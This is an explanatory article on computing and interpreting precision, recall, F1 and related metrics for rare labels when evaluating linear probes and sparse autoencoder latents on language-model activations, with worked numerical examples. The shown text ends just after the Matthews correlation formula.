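# Precision, recall and F1 for rare labels in probing: linear probes and sparse autoencoder latents

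## What is a probe tested on, and why are most of its labels rare?

Probing tests whether the numbers inside a neural network reveal a given property of the input, for example that a word starts with S, a noun is plural, or a white knight stands on f3 in a chess game. The researcher records these numbers for many inputs, with and without the property, and checks whether a simple classifier can tell the two groups apart. A single study often tests dozens or hundreds of properties, and most of them hold for only a small share of the inputs. Researchers therefore usually report precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct), recall (the share of positive examples that the classifier finds) and F1, which combines the two in one number.

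A label is a yes/no property that a probe is used to detect. An example is positive for a label if it has the property, and negative otherwise.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The model's layers then transform these lists in sequence. The numbers a layer computes are its activations, and those for one token form a vector, x. *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing* (Shapiro, Paullada and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2021) uses a multilingual version of Google's BERT model, in which x has 768 entries at each of 12 layers.

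No single entry need mean anything to a human reader, so a linear probe combines all of them. It gives each entry a weight, adds up the weighted entries and adds a constant:

s = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The score s can be any number. The sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts it to an estimated probability, between 0 and 1, that the label holds. The probe predicts "yes" if this probability is above a threshold. The default threshold is 0.5, which is equivalent to requiring s to be above 0. Suppose x = (2, 1, −1), w = (1.5, −0.5, 1) and b = −1. Then s = 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5 and σ(s) is about 0.62, so the probe predicts "yes" at a threshold of 0.5 and "no" at 0.7.

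The usual way to train a probe is logistic regression, which fits w and b to labelled examples by minimising the sum of −log σ(s) over the positive examples and −log(1 − σ(s)) over the negative ones. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that this problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The network stays frozen during this process, and the researcher then scores the probe on examples that were not used in training.

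A linear probe detects information only in a form that a weighted sum can pick out, so if the probe fails, the information may still be there in another form. Alain and Bengio give the example of a photograph that may or may not show a lion. A printout of the file's raw bytes contains the same information as the picture, but nobody could quickly tell from the printout whether there is a lion. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, a later layer cannot contain more information about the answer than an earlier one. Yet in the image classifiers that Alain and Bengio tested, linear probes generally did better at deeper layers.

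### What a good probe score shows

If a probe does well on new examples, the property can at least be predicted from the activations. This conclusion needs a control, because a probe with enough weights can memorise which words carry which label, and its score may then reflect the probe more than the network. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check, which Belinkov (2021) describes in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the field. The researcher gives every word a random label, trains the same kind of probe on the random labels, and subtracts that probe's score from the score of the probe trained on the real labels. A large difference is evidence against memorisation. Shapiro and colleagues drew their random labels at the rates of the real ones, so a label true of 4 tokens in 100 had a 4% chance of being assigned to any given word.

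Simple cues in the data can also inflate a probe's score. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed 16 language models for the spelling of words, and compared their probes with predictors that used only crude facts about the word, such as its length or the set of letters in it. Beating such predictors doesn't show where the property came from. When a model is about to complete "The last letter of the word 'cat' is", a probe at that position may pick up information that was stored with the word or that the model computed because of the question.

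A probe's score doesn't show whether the network uses the property. Belinkov says this is because researchers train the network on its own task and the probe on a different one, then score the probe without using the network's predictions.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether probes can detect a property that could not have helped a network with its task. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one experiment, they trained only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help tell the answers apart, and then probed the networks for tense. They did the same for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object. Across four kinds of network and all three properties, probing accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the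 accuracy on networks trained on the same amount of ordinary, mixed data. Much of the signal came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with, but some remained when the networks learned their word vectors from scratch.

To find out whether a model uses a property, one has to intervene on the model. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's activations by repeatedly training a linear probe and projecting out the direction it found. They then measured how much worse BERT's word predictions became. A probe's performance on a property did not correlate with how much removing that property harmed the predictions.

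*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) found a similar split in small models, with only two layers, that predict closing brackets. Probes could recover how deeply nested each position was, but deleting the depth direction from the activations did not hurt the models' performance on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the attention link between a closing bracket and its opening partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014. The models may still use depth, because further interventions on the inputs to the attention mechanism indicated that the decoded directions help to compute that link.

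Activations can also influence a model's answer when a probe can barely read the label from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this in the middle layers of image models that count objects. In the final layers, linear probes could read the count clearly from the same image patches, but the activations there no longer influenced the answer.

### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

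A linear probe needs labelled examples, and it finds only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, learns from activations alone. It is a second, smaller network that turns the vector x into a much longer vector f, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds x from f. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, who studied whether SAEs pick up the first letter of a token, give the two steps in essentially this form:

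f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. Each entry of f is the activation of one latent, a unit of the SAE. W_dec has one column for each latent, so the reconstruction x̂ is a sum of a few columns, each scaled by its latent's activation, plus a constant vector. Some papers call the latents "features", but Chanin and colleagues reserve that word for the concepts the model represents, which a latent may or may not match.

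Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, who trained SAEs on models of chess and Othello games, expanded 512 activations into 4,096 or 8,192 latents. With that much room, an SAE could rebuild x well while using a great many latents at once, so training also puts a price on activity. The basic version minimises the average of

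‖x − x̂‖ + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

where the first term is the reconstruction error, the second is the total activity, and the number λ sets the price. A higher λ makes for a sparser SAE. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents above zero on one input, and a low L0 means a sparser SAE. In an SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 50, about 0.3% of the latents are active on a typical input.

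For a single latent, the encoder comes down to

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

with wᵢ as row i of W_enc. This is the formula of a linear probe with a cut at zero. The simplest way to turn the latent into a yes/no classifier is to predict "yes" whenever fᵢ > 0. Karvonen and colleagues use a more general rule: they estimate the highest value that the latent reaches over a large set of activations, and predict "yes" if fᵢ exceeds some fraction t of that maximum. For a latent with a maximum of 8 and t = 0.1, the threshold is 0.8.

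The weights of this classifier are learned without supervision, by training the SAE to reconstruct x with few latents. Researchers use labelled data only afterwards, to choose which latent should detect a label such as "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe for each letter and chose the latent whose encoder weights were closest in direction to the probe's. Karvonen and colleagues tried every latent on every label and kept the one with the best F1.

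A shared direction also does not show that the model relies on a latent. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers decomposed a probe for true and false statements into SAE latents and switched some of them off. Switching off latents selected using information about how they activate changed the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as switching off the latents best aligned with the probe.

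### Binary, multiclass and multilabel tasks

A task with one yes/no question, such as whether the main verb is in the past tense, is binary. In a multiclass task exactly one of several labels holds for each example. The first letter of an English token is a case in point, with 26 options of which one is right. A multiclass probe computes a score for each option and usually converts the scores with the softmax function,

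pₖ = e^(sₖ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

which forces the probabilities to sum to 1. If the estimate for S goes up, the estimates for the other letters must together come down.

In a multilabel task, any number of labels may hold for the same example. A Hebrew pronoun, for instance, can be third person, feminine and singular at once. Shapiro and colleagues gave each token a row of cells, one for each label, with a 1 where the label holds and a 0 elsewhere. Their probe computes a separate sigmoid for each cell, so one label's probability can rise without lowering another's. In this scheme, the Hebrew pronouns *hi* ("she") and *hen* (the feminine "they") differ only in the cells for singular and plural. The number of labels ranged from 35 for Korean to 89 for Finnish. A multiclass task would need a class for every combination of labels, but the number of combinations grows quickly and many would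 have hardly any training examples.

A multilabel task is already a list of yes/no questions, and a multiclass task becomes one if we ask about each class separately. For example, the token "short" is positive for S and negative for the other 25 letters. Acharya and colleagues treat the first letter as a single question and measure how often the top-scoring letter is correct. Chanin and colleagues score each letter separately, using a different latent for each. Their approach no longer guarantees exactly one answer, because SAE training doesn't require exactly one of the 26 latents to be active. The latents for S and H may both be active on the same token, or none of the 26 may be.

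### Where the rarity comes from

The prevalence of a label, written π, is the share of examples that are positive for it. Its average over a whole task follows from a count. If a task has L labels, and on average m of them hold for an example, then

mean π = m / L

because it makes no difference to the total whether we add up the positives label by label or example by example. In a multiclass task m is always 1. The 26 letters therefore have a mean prevalence of 1/26, or 3.8%, with S well above that figure and X far below it.

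Karvonen and colleagues describe a chess position with one label for each combination of the 64 squares and 12 piece types (six for each side), which gives 64 × 12 = 768 labels. Each label records whether that type of piece is on that square. A game begins with 32 pieces. Captures remove pieces and promotion replaces a pawn with another piece, so at most 32 of the 768 labels can be true in any position. Mean prevalence is therefore at most 32/768, or 4.2%.

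The rarity of labels depends on how many alternatives there are for each square, and a large board with many labels is not enough to produce it. In chess, an occupied square makes one label true and eleven false, and at least half the squares are empty. Othello also has 64 squares, but only two labels for each, one for each player's discs. Every move adds a disc and no disc ever leaves the board, so mean prevalence rises from 3.1% in the starting position, which has four discs, to 50% when the board is full.

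| Task | Labels | Labels that hold for one example | Mean prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First letter of a token | 26 | exactly 1 | 3.8% |
| Chess board | 768 | at most 32 | at most 4.2% |
| Othello board | 128 | at most 64 | at most 50% |

Within one task, prevalence can vary widely between labels. There is always exactly one white king, so the 64 labels for its position average 1.6%. White has at most eight pawns, so the 64 labels for their positions average at most 12.5%, and 16 of those are never true because a pawn cannot stand on the first or last row. Labels that describe the whole position can be common. Karvonen and colleagues include a label for whether the player to move still has a queen, which is true for long stretches of many games. They also include a label for whether an en passant capture is legal, which can be true only on the move right after the opponent has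 advanced a pawn two squares.

For chess pieces, 4.2% is a loose upper bound on the share of positive labels, because captures remove pieces as the game goes on. Karvonen and colleagues also exclude every piece on its starting square, since early in a game one can guess where those pieces are from the length of the transcript. After each side has advanced one pawn, all 32 pieces are still on the board, but only two count as positives.

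## How are precision, recall and F1 computed for one label?

To compute any of the three measures, one compares a classifier's yes/no predictions for a label with the true answers. The method is the same for a linear probe and for an SAE latent with a threshold. Each example in the test set falls into one of four groups:

- True positives (TP): the label holds and the classifier predicts "yes".
- False positives (FP), or false alarms: the label does not hold, but the classifier predicts "yes".
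- False negatives (FN), or misses: the label holds, but the classifier predicts "no".
- True negatives (TN): the label does not hold and the classifier predicts "no".

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 tokens and 100 of them are positive for the label, so π is 1%. Probe A predicts "yes" for 200 tokens, and 80 of those predictions are correct. Probe B predicts "yes" for 80 tokens, and 60 of those predictions are correct.

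| | TP | FP | FN | TN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe A | 80 | 120 | 20 | 9,780 |
| Probe B | 60 | 20 | 40 | 9,880 |

In terms of these counts, precision and recall are:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Probe A has a precision of 80/200 = 0.40 and a recall of 80/100 = 0.80. Probe B has a precision of 60/80 = 0.75 and a recall of 60/100 = 0.60. Neither formula includes true negatives, unlike accuracy, which is the share of all predictions that are correct.

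*A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) describes precision and recall as estimates of two conditional probabilities. For probe A, the label has about a 40% chance of holding when the probe predicts "yes" (precision), and the probe has about an 80% chance of predicting "yes" when the label holds (recall). The denominator of recall is the number of positives in the test set, which is the same for every classifier, while the denominator of precision is the number of positive predictions, which varies between classifiers.

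Neither precision nor recall is much use alone, because it is easy to push one of them to 1 by letting the other fall. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tokens have the label. A classifier that predicts "yes" for every token has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.01. If it predicts "yes" for only one token and is right, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.01.

### F1 as a harmonic mean

F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) by taking their harmonic mean. To compute a harmonic mean, one takes the reciprocal of each number, averages the reciprocals, and takes the reciprocal of the result:

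F1 = 1 / [½ (1/P + 1/R)] = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 can also be written in terms of the counts. Since 1/P = (TP + FP)/TP and 1/R = (TP + FN)/TP, the average of the two reciprocals is

½ (1/P + 1/R) = (2TP + FP + FN) / 2TP

and therefore

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is 160/(160 + 120 + 20) = 0.533 for probe A and 120/(120 + 20 + 40) = 0.667 for probe B. The denominator is the number of positive predictions plus the number of positive examples, which is 200 + 100 for probe A.

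The harmonic mean stays near the lower of the two values. This table compares it with the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) and the geometric mean (the square root of P × R):

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Yes" to every token | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.505 | 0.100 | 0.020 |
| Probe A | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.600 | 0.566 | 0.533 |
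| Probe B | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.675 | 0.671 | 0.667 |

A classifier that ignores its input scores 0.505 on the arithmetic mean of precision and recall, not far behind probe A, but its F1 is only 0.020. Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, compare F1 to a logical "and" because it is poor if either precision or recall is poor. F1 is always less than twice the lower of the two.

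### Where F1 comes from, and how well founded it is

F1 comes from information retrieval, the study of search systems, where the positives are the documents relevant to a query and the positive predictions are the documents that the system returns. Van Rijsbergen (1979), in *Evaluation*, a chapter of his textbook *Information Retrieval*, starts from the mismatch between these two sets. He counts the documents that belong to one set but not the other, and divides by the combined size of the two sets:

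E = (FP + FN) / (2TP + FP + FN)

A low E is good, and E = 1 − F1. For probe A, E is 140/300, or 0.467.

Van Rijsbergen also derives a more general form of E, which he had published in a 1974 paper, from assumptions about what users want. One assumption is that each further gain in recall is worth less than the last. A user might give up one point of precision for one more point of recall, but refuse to make the same trade again. On a plot of precision against recall, the points that such a user finds equally good form curves that bend towards the origin. Points with the same harmonic mean also form curves of this shape.

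Christen and colleagues object that other averages do too, including the geometric mean, so the argument is not specific to the harmonic mean. Van Rijsbergen also says his framework does not lead to a unique measure. The choice is therefore partly a convention. It matters most when precision and recall are far apart. For probes A and B it makes little difference, since all three means in the table rank B first.

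A second objection from Christen and colleagues is that F1 weights precision and recall differently for different classifiers. They rewrite it as an ordinary weighted average,

F1 = pR + (1 − p)P, where p = P / (P + R)

For probe A, p is 0.40/1.20, so recall gets a weight of one third, while for probe B it gets 0.56. Christen and colleagues think this is inappropriate, because the importance of recall should depend on the problem and not on the classifier. But the formula always gives the larger weight to the lower of the two values, which is why people choose the harmonic mean. The arithmetic mean has fixed weights, but it gives a score of 0.505 to a classifier that predicts "yes" for every example.

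Very different classifiers can also have the same F1. In an example from the same review, 300 of 1,000 objects are positive. One classifier has a precision of 0.942 and a recall of 0.650, and another has a precision of 0.654 and a recall of 0.933, but both have an F1 of 0.769. Christen and colleagues therefore recommend always reporting precision and recall alongside F1.

Van Rijsbergen's measure got its name later. In 1992 the organisers of the fourth Message Understanding Conference (MUC-4) wanted a single number to rank systems that extracted details of terrorist incidents from texts. Chinchor, in *MUC-4 Evaluation Metrics*, adopted van Rijsbergen's measure and called it the F-measure. She approved of the way it ranks a system with 50% precision and 50% recall (F1 = 0.50) above one with 80% and 20% (F1 = 0.32), although the sums are equal. The letter F seems to have been chosen by accident.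 According to an account that Christen and colleagues quote, someone mistook a different function F in van Rijsbergen's book for the definition of the measure.

### F-beta: giving recall more or less weight

F1 is one member of a family of measures. The general version, F-beta, has a parameter β that sets how much recall matters relative to precision:

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R) = (1 + β²)TP / [(1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP]

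With β = 1 this is F1. As β approaches 0 the score approaches precision, and as β grows it approaches recall. The most common alternatives are F2, which favours recall, and F0.5, which favours precision. A miss counts four times as much as a false alarm in the denominator of F2, and a quarter as much in the denominator of F0.5.

For probe A:

F2 = 5 × 80 / (5 × 80 + 4 × 20 + 120) = 400/600 = 0.667

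F0.5 = 1.25 × 80 / (1.25 × 80 + 0.25 × 20 + 120) = 100/225 = 0.444

The same calculation for probe B gives 300/480 = 0.625 and 75/105 = 0.714.

| | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe A | 0.444 | 0.533 | 0.667 |
| Probe B | 0.714 | 0.667 | 0.625 |

Probe B scores higher on F1 and F0.5, but probe A scores higher on F2. The ranking changes at a β of about 1.67. Which probe is better therefore depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a person will check every token the probe flags, a false alarm only takes up some of their time, so F2 may be the more sensible choice.

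People usually explain β by saying that recall is β times as important as precision. Van Rijsbergen gives this phrase a precise meaning, which also explains why the formula contains β². F_β is the reciprocal of

α/P + (1 − α)/R, where α = 1 / (1 + β²)

A small increase in precision reduces this sum at a rate of α/P², and a small increase in recall reduces it at a rate of (1 − α)/R². The two rates are equal when R²/P² = (1 − α)/α = β², that is, when R/P = β. (Van Rijsbergen prints the ratio as P/R, but that does not follow from his own formula.) With β = 2, a user is willing to swap a little precision for the same amount of recall when recall is twice precision, as it is for probe A. The phrase "twice as important" is easy to misread, because when precision and recall are equal, a small gain in recall is worth four times as much as the same gain in precision.

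### The Jaccard index

Some studies report the Jaccard index, J, instead of F1. Researchers in image recognition know it as intersection over union. It uses the same three counts:

J = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

The denominator counts the tokens that are positive, flagged by the classifier, or both, and J is the share of these that the classifier gets right. J is 80/220 = 0.364 for probe A and 60/120 = 0.5 for probe B. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2021) proposed using J, under the name F-star, because it is easier to interpret than F1.

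Each measure can be computed from the other:

J = F1 / (2 − F1) and F1 = 2J / (1 + J)

To see why, write F1 as 2TP/(2TP + e), where e = FP + FN is the number of errors. Then 2 − F1 = (2TP + 2e)/(2TP + e), and dividing F1 by this gives TP/(TP + e), which is J. J increases whenever F1 does, so the two rank classifiers in the same order on a single label. J is lower than F1 except at 0 and 1, so a reader who compares a J from one study with an F1 from another will underrate the first study's classifier.

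F1 and J can rank classifiers differently when averaged over labels. Suppose one classifier has F1 scores of 1 and 0 on two labels, and another has 0.6 on both. The second has the higher mean F1 (0.6 against 0.5), but the first has the higher mean J (0.5 against 0.43).

J also shows more clearly than F1 how low precision and recall can be. Neither can be lower than J, because J's denominator includes every false alarm and every miss. If a paper reports only an F1 of 0.8, J is 0.8/1.2 = 0.67, so precision and recall must both be at least 0.67.

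### When the formulas divide by zero

Precision is undefined if the classifier makes no positive predictions, because TP + FP is then 0. Recall is undefined if the test set contains no positives, because TP + FN is then 0. The count formula for F1 still works in most of these situations:

| Situation | Precision | Recall | F1 from the counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positives exist, but the classifier never predicts "yes" | undefined | 0 | 0 |
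| No positives exist, but the classifier sometimes predicts "yes" | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| No positives exist and the classifier never predicts "yes" | undefined | undefined | undefined |

All of this is common with rare labels. An SAE latent may not be active on any token in the test set. The test set may also contain no positives. If a label has a prevalence of 0.1% and we draw 1,000 tokens at random, the chance of no positives is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Some labels can never be positive, such as the 32 of the 768 chess labels that put a pawn on the first or last row.

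Software packages handle these situations differently. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, *f1_score* uses the count formula. If TP, FP and FN are all 0, it returns 0 with a warning by default. The user can change this value to 1 or to "not a number", which leaves the label out of the average. The documentation for version 1.3 gave a broader rule, which set the F-score to 0 by default whenever precision or recall was undefined. Both rules give the same result by default, but results under other settings may depend on the version.

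According to its documentation page *Precision*, the R package yardstick instead returns a missing value for precision if a classifier makes no positive predictions on a binary task, and it drops such values when it averages precision over several classes. Its F-measure for a binary task is also missing when there are no positive predictions. A latent that is never active would therefore get an F1 of 0 from scikit-learn and a missing value from yardstick.

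Forman and Scholz show how much this can matter. They classified news texts using four-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into four parts and tests on each part a classifier trained on the other three. Each part had 4 positives and 372 negatives. On one part the classifier made no positive predictions, and on the other three its F1 was 67%, 100% and 100%. The average is 67% if the first part counts as 0, and 89% if it is skipped. Skipping it is hard to defend, because the classifier missed all four positives there, so its recall was 0. Skipping a silent latent is hard to defend too, because it would then hurt the average less than a latent that finds one positive in ten.

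If a label has no positives in the test set, a score of 0 is harder to justify, because a classifier that never predicts "yes" for that label has made no mistakes. Under scikit-learn's default, even a perfect classifier would have a mean F1 of at most 736/768, or 0.958, on the chess labels. But a score of 1 would reward a classifier for never predicting "yes" when there were no positives to find.

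Leaving out only the undefined scores does not fully solve this. For example, 80 of 100 labels have positives and an F1 of 0.7 each, and the other 20 have no positives. The classifier never predicts "yes" for 15 of those 20, so their F1 is undefined. It makes one false positive prediction on each of the other 5, so their F1 is 0.

| Treatment of the 20 labels without positives | Mean F1 |
| --- | --- |
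| Count all 20 as 0 | 0.56 |
| Leave out the 15 undefined scores, count 5 as 0 | 0.66 |
| Count the 15 undefined scores as 1, count 5 as 0 | 0.71 |
| Leave out all 20 | 0.70 |

The predictions are identical in every row. If we leave out only the undefined scores, a single false alarm among thousands of tokens brings a label back into the average with a score of 0. It is better to exclude labels by their number of positives, before looking at any predictions, and to report how many were excluded. We then need to count false alarms on the excluded labels separately, because they no longer affect the average.

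## Why is accuracy misleading for rare labels, and what does F1 leave out?

Accuracy is (TP + TN) divided by the number of examples. Probe A finds 80 of the 100 positive tokens and correctly predicts "no" for 9,780 of the 9,900 others, so its accuracy is 9,860/10,000, or 98.6%. A classifier that predicts "no" for every token has a higher accuracy, 99.0%, because it is right about all 9,900 negatives, even though it finds none of the positive tokens.

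The true negatives swamp the count. Probe A's 80 true positives make up less than 1% of its correct predictions. If N is the number of examples, the gap between a probe and the classifier that always predicts "no" is

(TP + TN)/N − (FP + TN)/N = (TP − FP)/N

so a probe has the higher accuracy only if more than half of its positive predictions are correct. Probe A falls short because 120 of its 200 positive predictions are wrong. Probe B, with a precision of 0.75, has an accuracy of 99.4%. But a probe that found a single positive and raised no false alarms would score 99.01%, which is also better than probe A, although it would miss 99 positives out of 100.

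Accuracy is still misleading when the labels of a multilabel task are pooled. On the chess board, a classifier that declares every square empty gets at least 736 of the 768 labels right, or 95.8%. *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure maximizers* (2013) describes F1 as striking a better balance between the rare and the common class than the error rate or Hamming loss, which is the share of wrong yes/no answers over all labels. Accuracy and F1 differ even for very good probes. On SynthSAEBench, a benchmark that tests SAEs on synthetic activations, linear probes have an accuracy of 0.9998 and an F1 of 0.974.

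### How prevalence changes precision and F1

The false-positive rate, f, is the share of negatives for which a classifier predicts "yes". For probe A it is 120/9,900, or 1.2%. That seems low next to a recall of 80%, but there are 99 negatives for every positive. Writing r for recall, we get

TP = πrN and FP = (1 − π)fN

and therefore

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

For probe A this is 0.008/(0.008 + 0.012) = 0.40. The formula is easier to use in terms of odds:

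precision / (1 − precision) = π/(1 − π) × r/f

Before the probe makes a prediction, the odds that a token is positive are 1 to 99. Probe A is 66 times as likely to flag a positive token as a negative one (0.8/0.0121), so the odds that a flagged token is positive are 66 to 99. At this prevalence, a probe with a recall of 0.8 needs a false-positive rate below 0.81% for most of the tokens it flags to be positive.

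Now suppose a researcher balances the test set by discarding negatives at random until 100 are left. Recall stays at 0.8, and the false-positive rate stays at about 1.2%, which now amounts to roughly one false alarm. Probe A's precision rises to 0.985 and its F1 from 0.533 to 0.883, although the probe has not changed. This table gives both probes' scores at four prevalences, with r and f held fixed:

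| Prevalence | Precision, probe A | F1, probe A | Precision, probe B | F1, probe B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.062 | 0.115 | 0.229 | 0.332 |
| 1% | 0.400 | 0.533 | 0.750 | 0.667 |
| 10% | 0.880 | 0.838 | 0.971 | 0.742 |
| 50% | 0.985 | 0.883 | 0.997 | 0.749 |

Prevalence also affects which probe has the higher F1. Probe B does when the label is rare, but probe A does once prevalence passes about 2.8%. A balanced test set produces few false alarms relative to true positives, so the probe with the higher recall gets the higher F1. A researcher who picks a probe on a balanced test set may therefore pick the worse one for ordinary text, where the label is rare.

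We can therefore compare F1 scores for the same label on the same test set, for example those of a linear probe and an SAE latent, but not scores for labels or test sets with different prevalences. If a study reports precision P, recall and prevalence, we can work out the false-positive rate,

f = πr(1 − P) / ((1 − π)P)

and put it into the precision formula with another value of π. A precision of 0.985 and a recall of 0.8 on a balanced test set become a precision of 0.40 at a prevalence of 1%. The conversion assumes that the negatives are of the same kind in both settings. If the researcher chose negatives that closely resemble the positives, the false-positive rate on ordinary text would probably be lower.

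### The baseline for F1

A classifier that predicts "yes" for every example has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, so

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

Among classifiers that ignore their input, always predicting "yes" gives the highest F1 on average. A classifier that predicts "yes" at random for a share q of the examples has a precision of about π, the share of examples that are positive, and a recall of about q. Its F1 is therefore about 2πq/(π + q), which increases with q and is highest at q = 1.

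The baseline F1, from always predicting "yes", is 0.020 at a prevalence of 1%, 0.182 at 10% and 0.667 at 50%. Christen and colleagues report a baseline of 0.513 for a real dataset of breast cancer cases in which 34.5% of the records are positive. Probe A's F1 of 0.533 is about 27 times the baseline for its label, but the same score on a balanced test set would be worse than always predicting "yes".

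### Objections to F1

Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, argues that F1 is unsuitable for most purposes, partly because the number of true negatives can change without affecting it. Christen and colleagues give an example of classifiers that share an F1 of 0.769, though one wrongly flags 100 of the 700 negatives and another only 12. If the label is cancer, this difference matters a great deal to the healthy people being tested.

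For search engines, leaving out true negatives is an advantage. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) points out that one might not want an arbitrarily large number of correctly rejected documents to inflate the score. The same goes for rare labels in probing, because it is easy to add negatives to a test set. If we add 90,000 tokens that probe A correctly rejects, its accuracy rises from 98.6% to 99.86%, while its F1 stays at 0.533. (Prevalence falls to 0.1% here, but F1 doesn't drop to 0.115 as in the table, because the new tokens are easy and the false-positive rate falls as well.)

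F1 still counts false positives. On a fixed test set, every negative example is either a true negative or a false positive, so a classifier with fewer true negatives has more false positives and, for the same recall, a lower F1. Powers notes that this argument fails when there are no true positives. F1 is then 0 regardless of the number of false positives.

F1 also changes if we swap the positive and negative classes. Powers gives the example of the word "water", which is a noun about 90% of the time and otherwise a verb. A tagger that always predicts "noun" has an F1 of 0.947 for nouns and 0 for verbs. Suppose another tagger uses the context and gets 81 of 90 nouns and 7 of 10 verbs right. This tagger partly distinguishes the two uses, but its F1 for nouns is lower, at 0.931. Powers reports that people who built such systems raised their F-scores by making them guess.

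Powers concedes that F1 is "not unreasonable" if only one class is of interest. That is usually the case for rare labels. For example, a researcher looking for a latent that detects S wants to know about the tokens that start with S. The positive class should then be the rare one. If we treat "does not start with S" as the positive class, F1 has the same fault as accuracy, and probe A scores 0.993, which is lower than the 0.995 we get by always predicting the common class.

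F1 can mislead when the property of interest is common. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2024), in *Topic Aware Probing*, probed BERT and the related model RoBERTa for whether a sentence uses a phrase such as "blow your own trumpet" idiomatically or literally. Their data had 2,016 idiomatic sentences and 550 literal ones, so always predicting "idiomatic" would give an F1 of 0.880. They argue that F1 suits a rare positive class but not a common one, because it focuses on the positives. They could have made "literal" the positive class, but thought this would change the task. They instead used the area under the ROC curve, on which guessing scores 0.5 however common the positive class is. A control probe trained on random vectors scored 0.505, and a probe on BERT's best layer scored 0.861 on sentences about topics it had seen in training.

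The same problem can come up within a single study. Most of the chess labels are rare, but the label for whether the player to move still has a queen is common. A high F1 on that label means little until we compare it with 2π/(1 + π), the F1 from always predicting the label when it applies to a fraction π of positions.

F1 also weights precision and recall differently for different classifiers, as it does for probes A and B. Hand and Christen (2017) raise this objection in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating record linkage algorithms*, where record linkage means deciding whether two database records refer to the same person or thing. On a given test set, the weights depend only on how many examples a classifier flags, so two classifiers get the same weights only if they flag equally many. Christen and colleagues suggest setting the thresholds so that both flag the same number.

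We can also express the trade-off in counts. Finding one more positive adds 2 to the numerator of F1 and 1 to its denominator, and removing a false alarm takes 1 off the denominator. For small changes, one extra true positive is worth

(2 − F1) / F1 = 1/J

avoided false alarms, where J is the Jaccard index. The rate is 2.75 for probe A and 2 for probe B, and it approaches 1 as a classifier approaches perfection. Nothing about the label or its use justifies these particular rates. But every measure that reduces both errors to one number has some such rate. For accuracy it is always 1, which is why accuracy favours classifiers that rarely predict "yes". A researcher who knows what the errors cost can choose F-beta, and readers can make their own trade-off if the study also reports precision and recall.

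F1 also depends on a single threshold. Probes A and B could be the same probe at different thresholds. If we lowered probe B's threshold until it flagged 200 tokens instead of 80, it might find 20 more positives and raise 100 more false alarms, which would give it exactly probe A's counts. The difference between their F1 scores, 0.533 and 0.667, would then come entirely from the threshold. A detector has to use some threshold, and for an SAE latent the step from inactive to active is an obvious candidate. F1 at the chosen threshold measures how well the detector works in use, but it is a poor guide to how well the underlying scores separate positives from negatives.

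### Balanced accuracy, Matthews correlation and measures of ranking

Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and specificity, where specificity is the share of negatives the classifier gets right, or 1 − f. For probe A it is (0.800 + 0.988)/2 = 0.894. This is the accuracy the probe would have if half the examples were positive. Always predicting "yes" and always predicting "no" both score 0.5.

Powers recommends a related measure called informedness, which is r − f. *Selecting a classification performance measure* notes that it is a linear transformation of balanced accuracy, equal to twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. Informedness fixes the fault that Powers found in F1, because the tagger that always predicts "noun" for "water" scores 0 and the one that uses the context scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

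Neither measure depends on prevalence, but both can be high despite many false positives when a label is rare. At a prevalence of 1%, one extra true positive counts as much as 99 fewer false positives. Suppose a classifier flags all 100 positives and 900 of the 9,900 negatives. Its balanced accuracy is 0.955, higher than probe A's, but 90% of its positive predictions are wrong and its F1 is 0.182.

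Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between predictions and true answers, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

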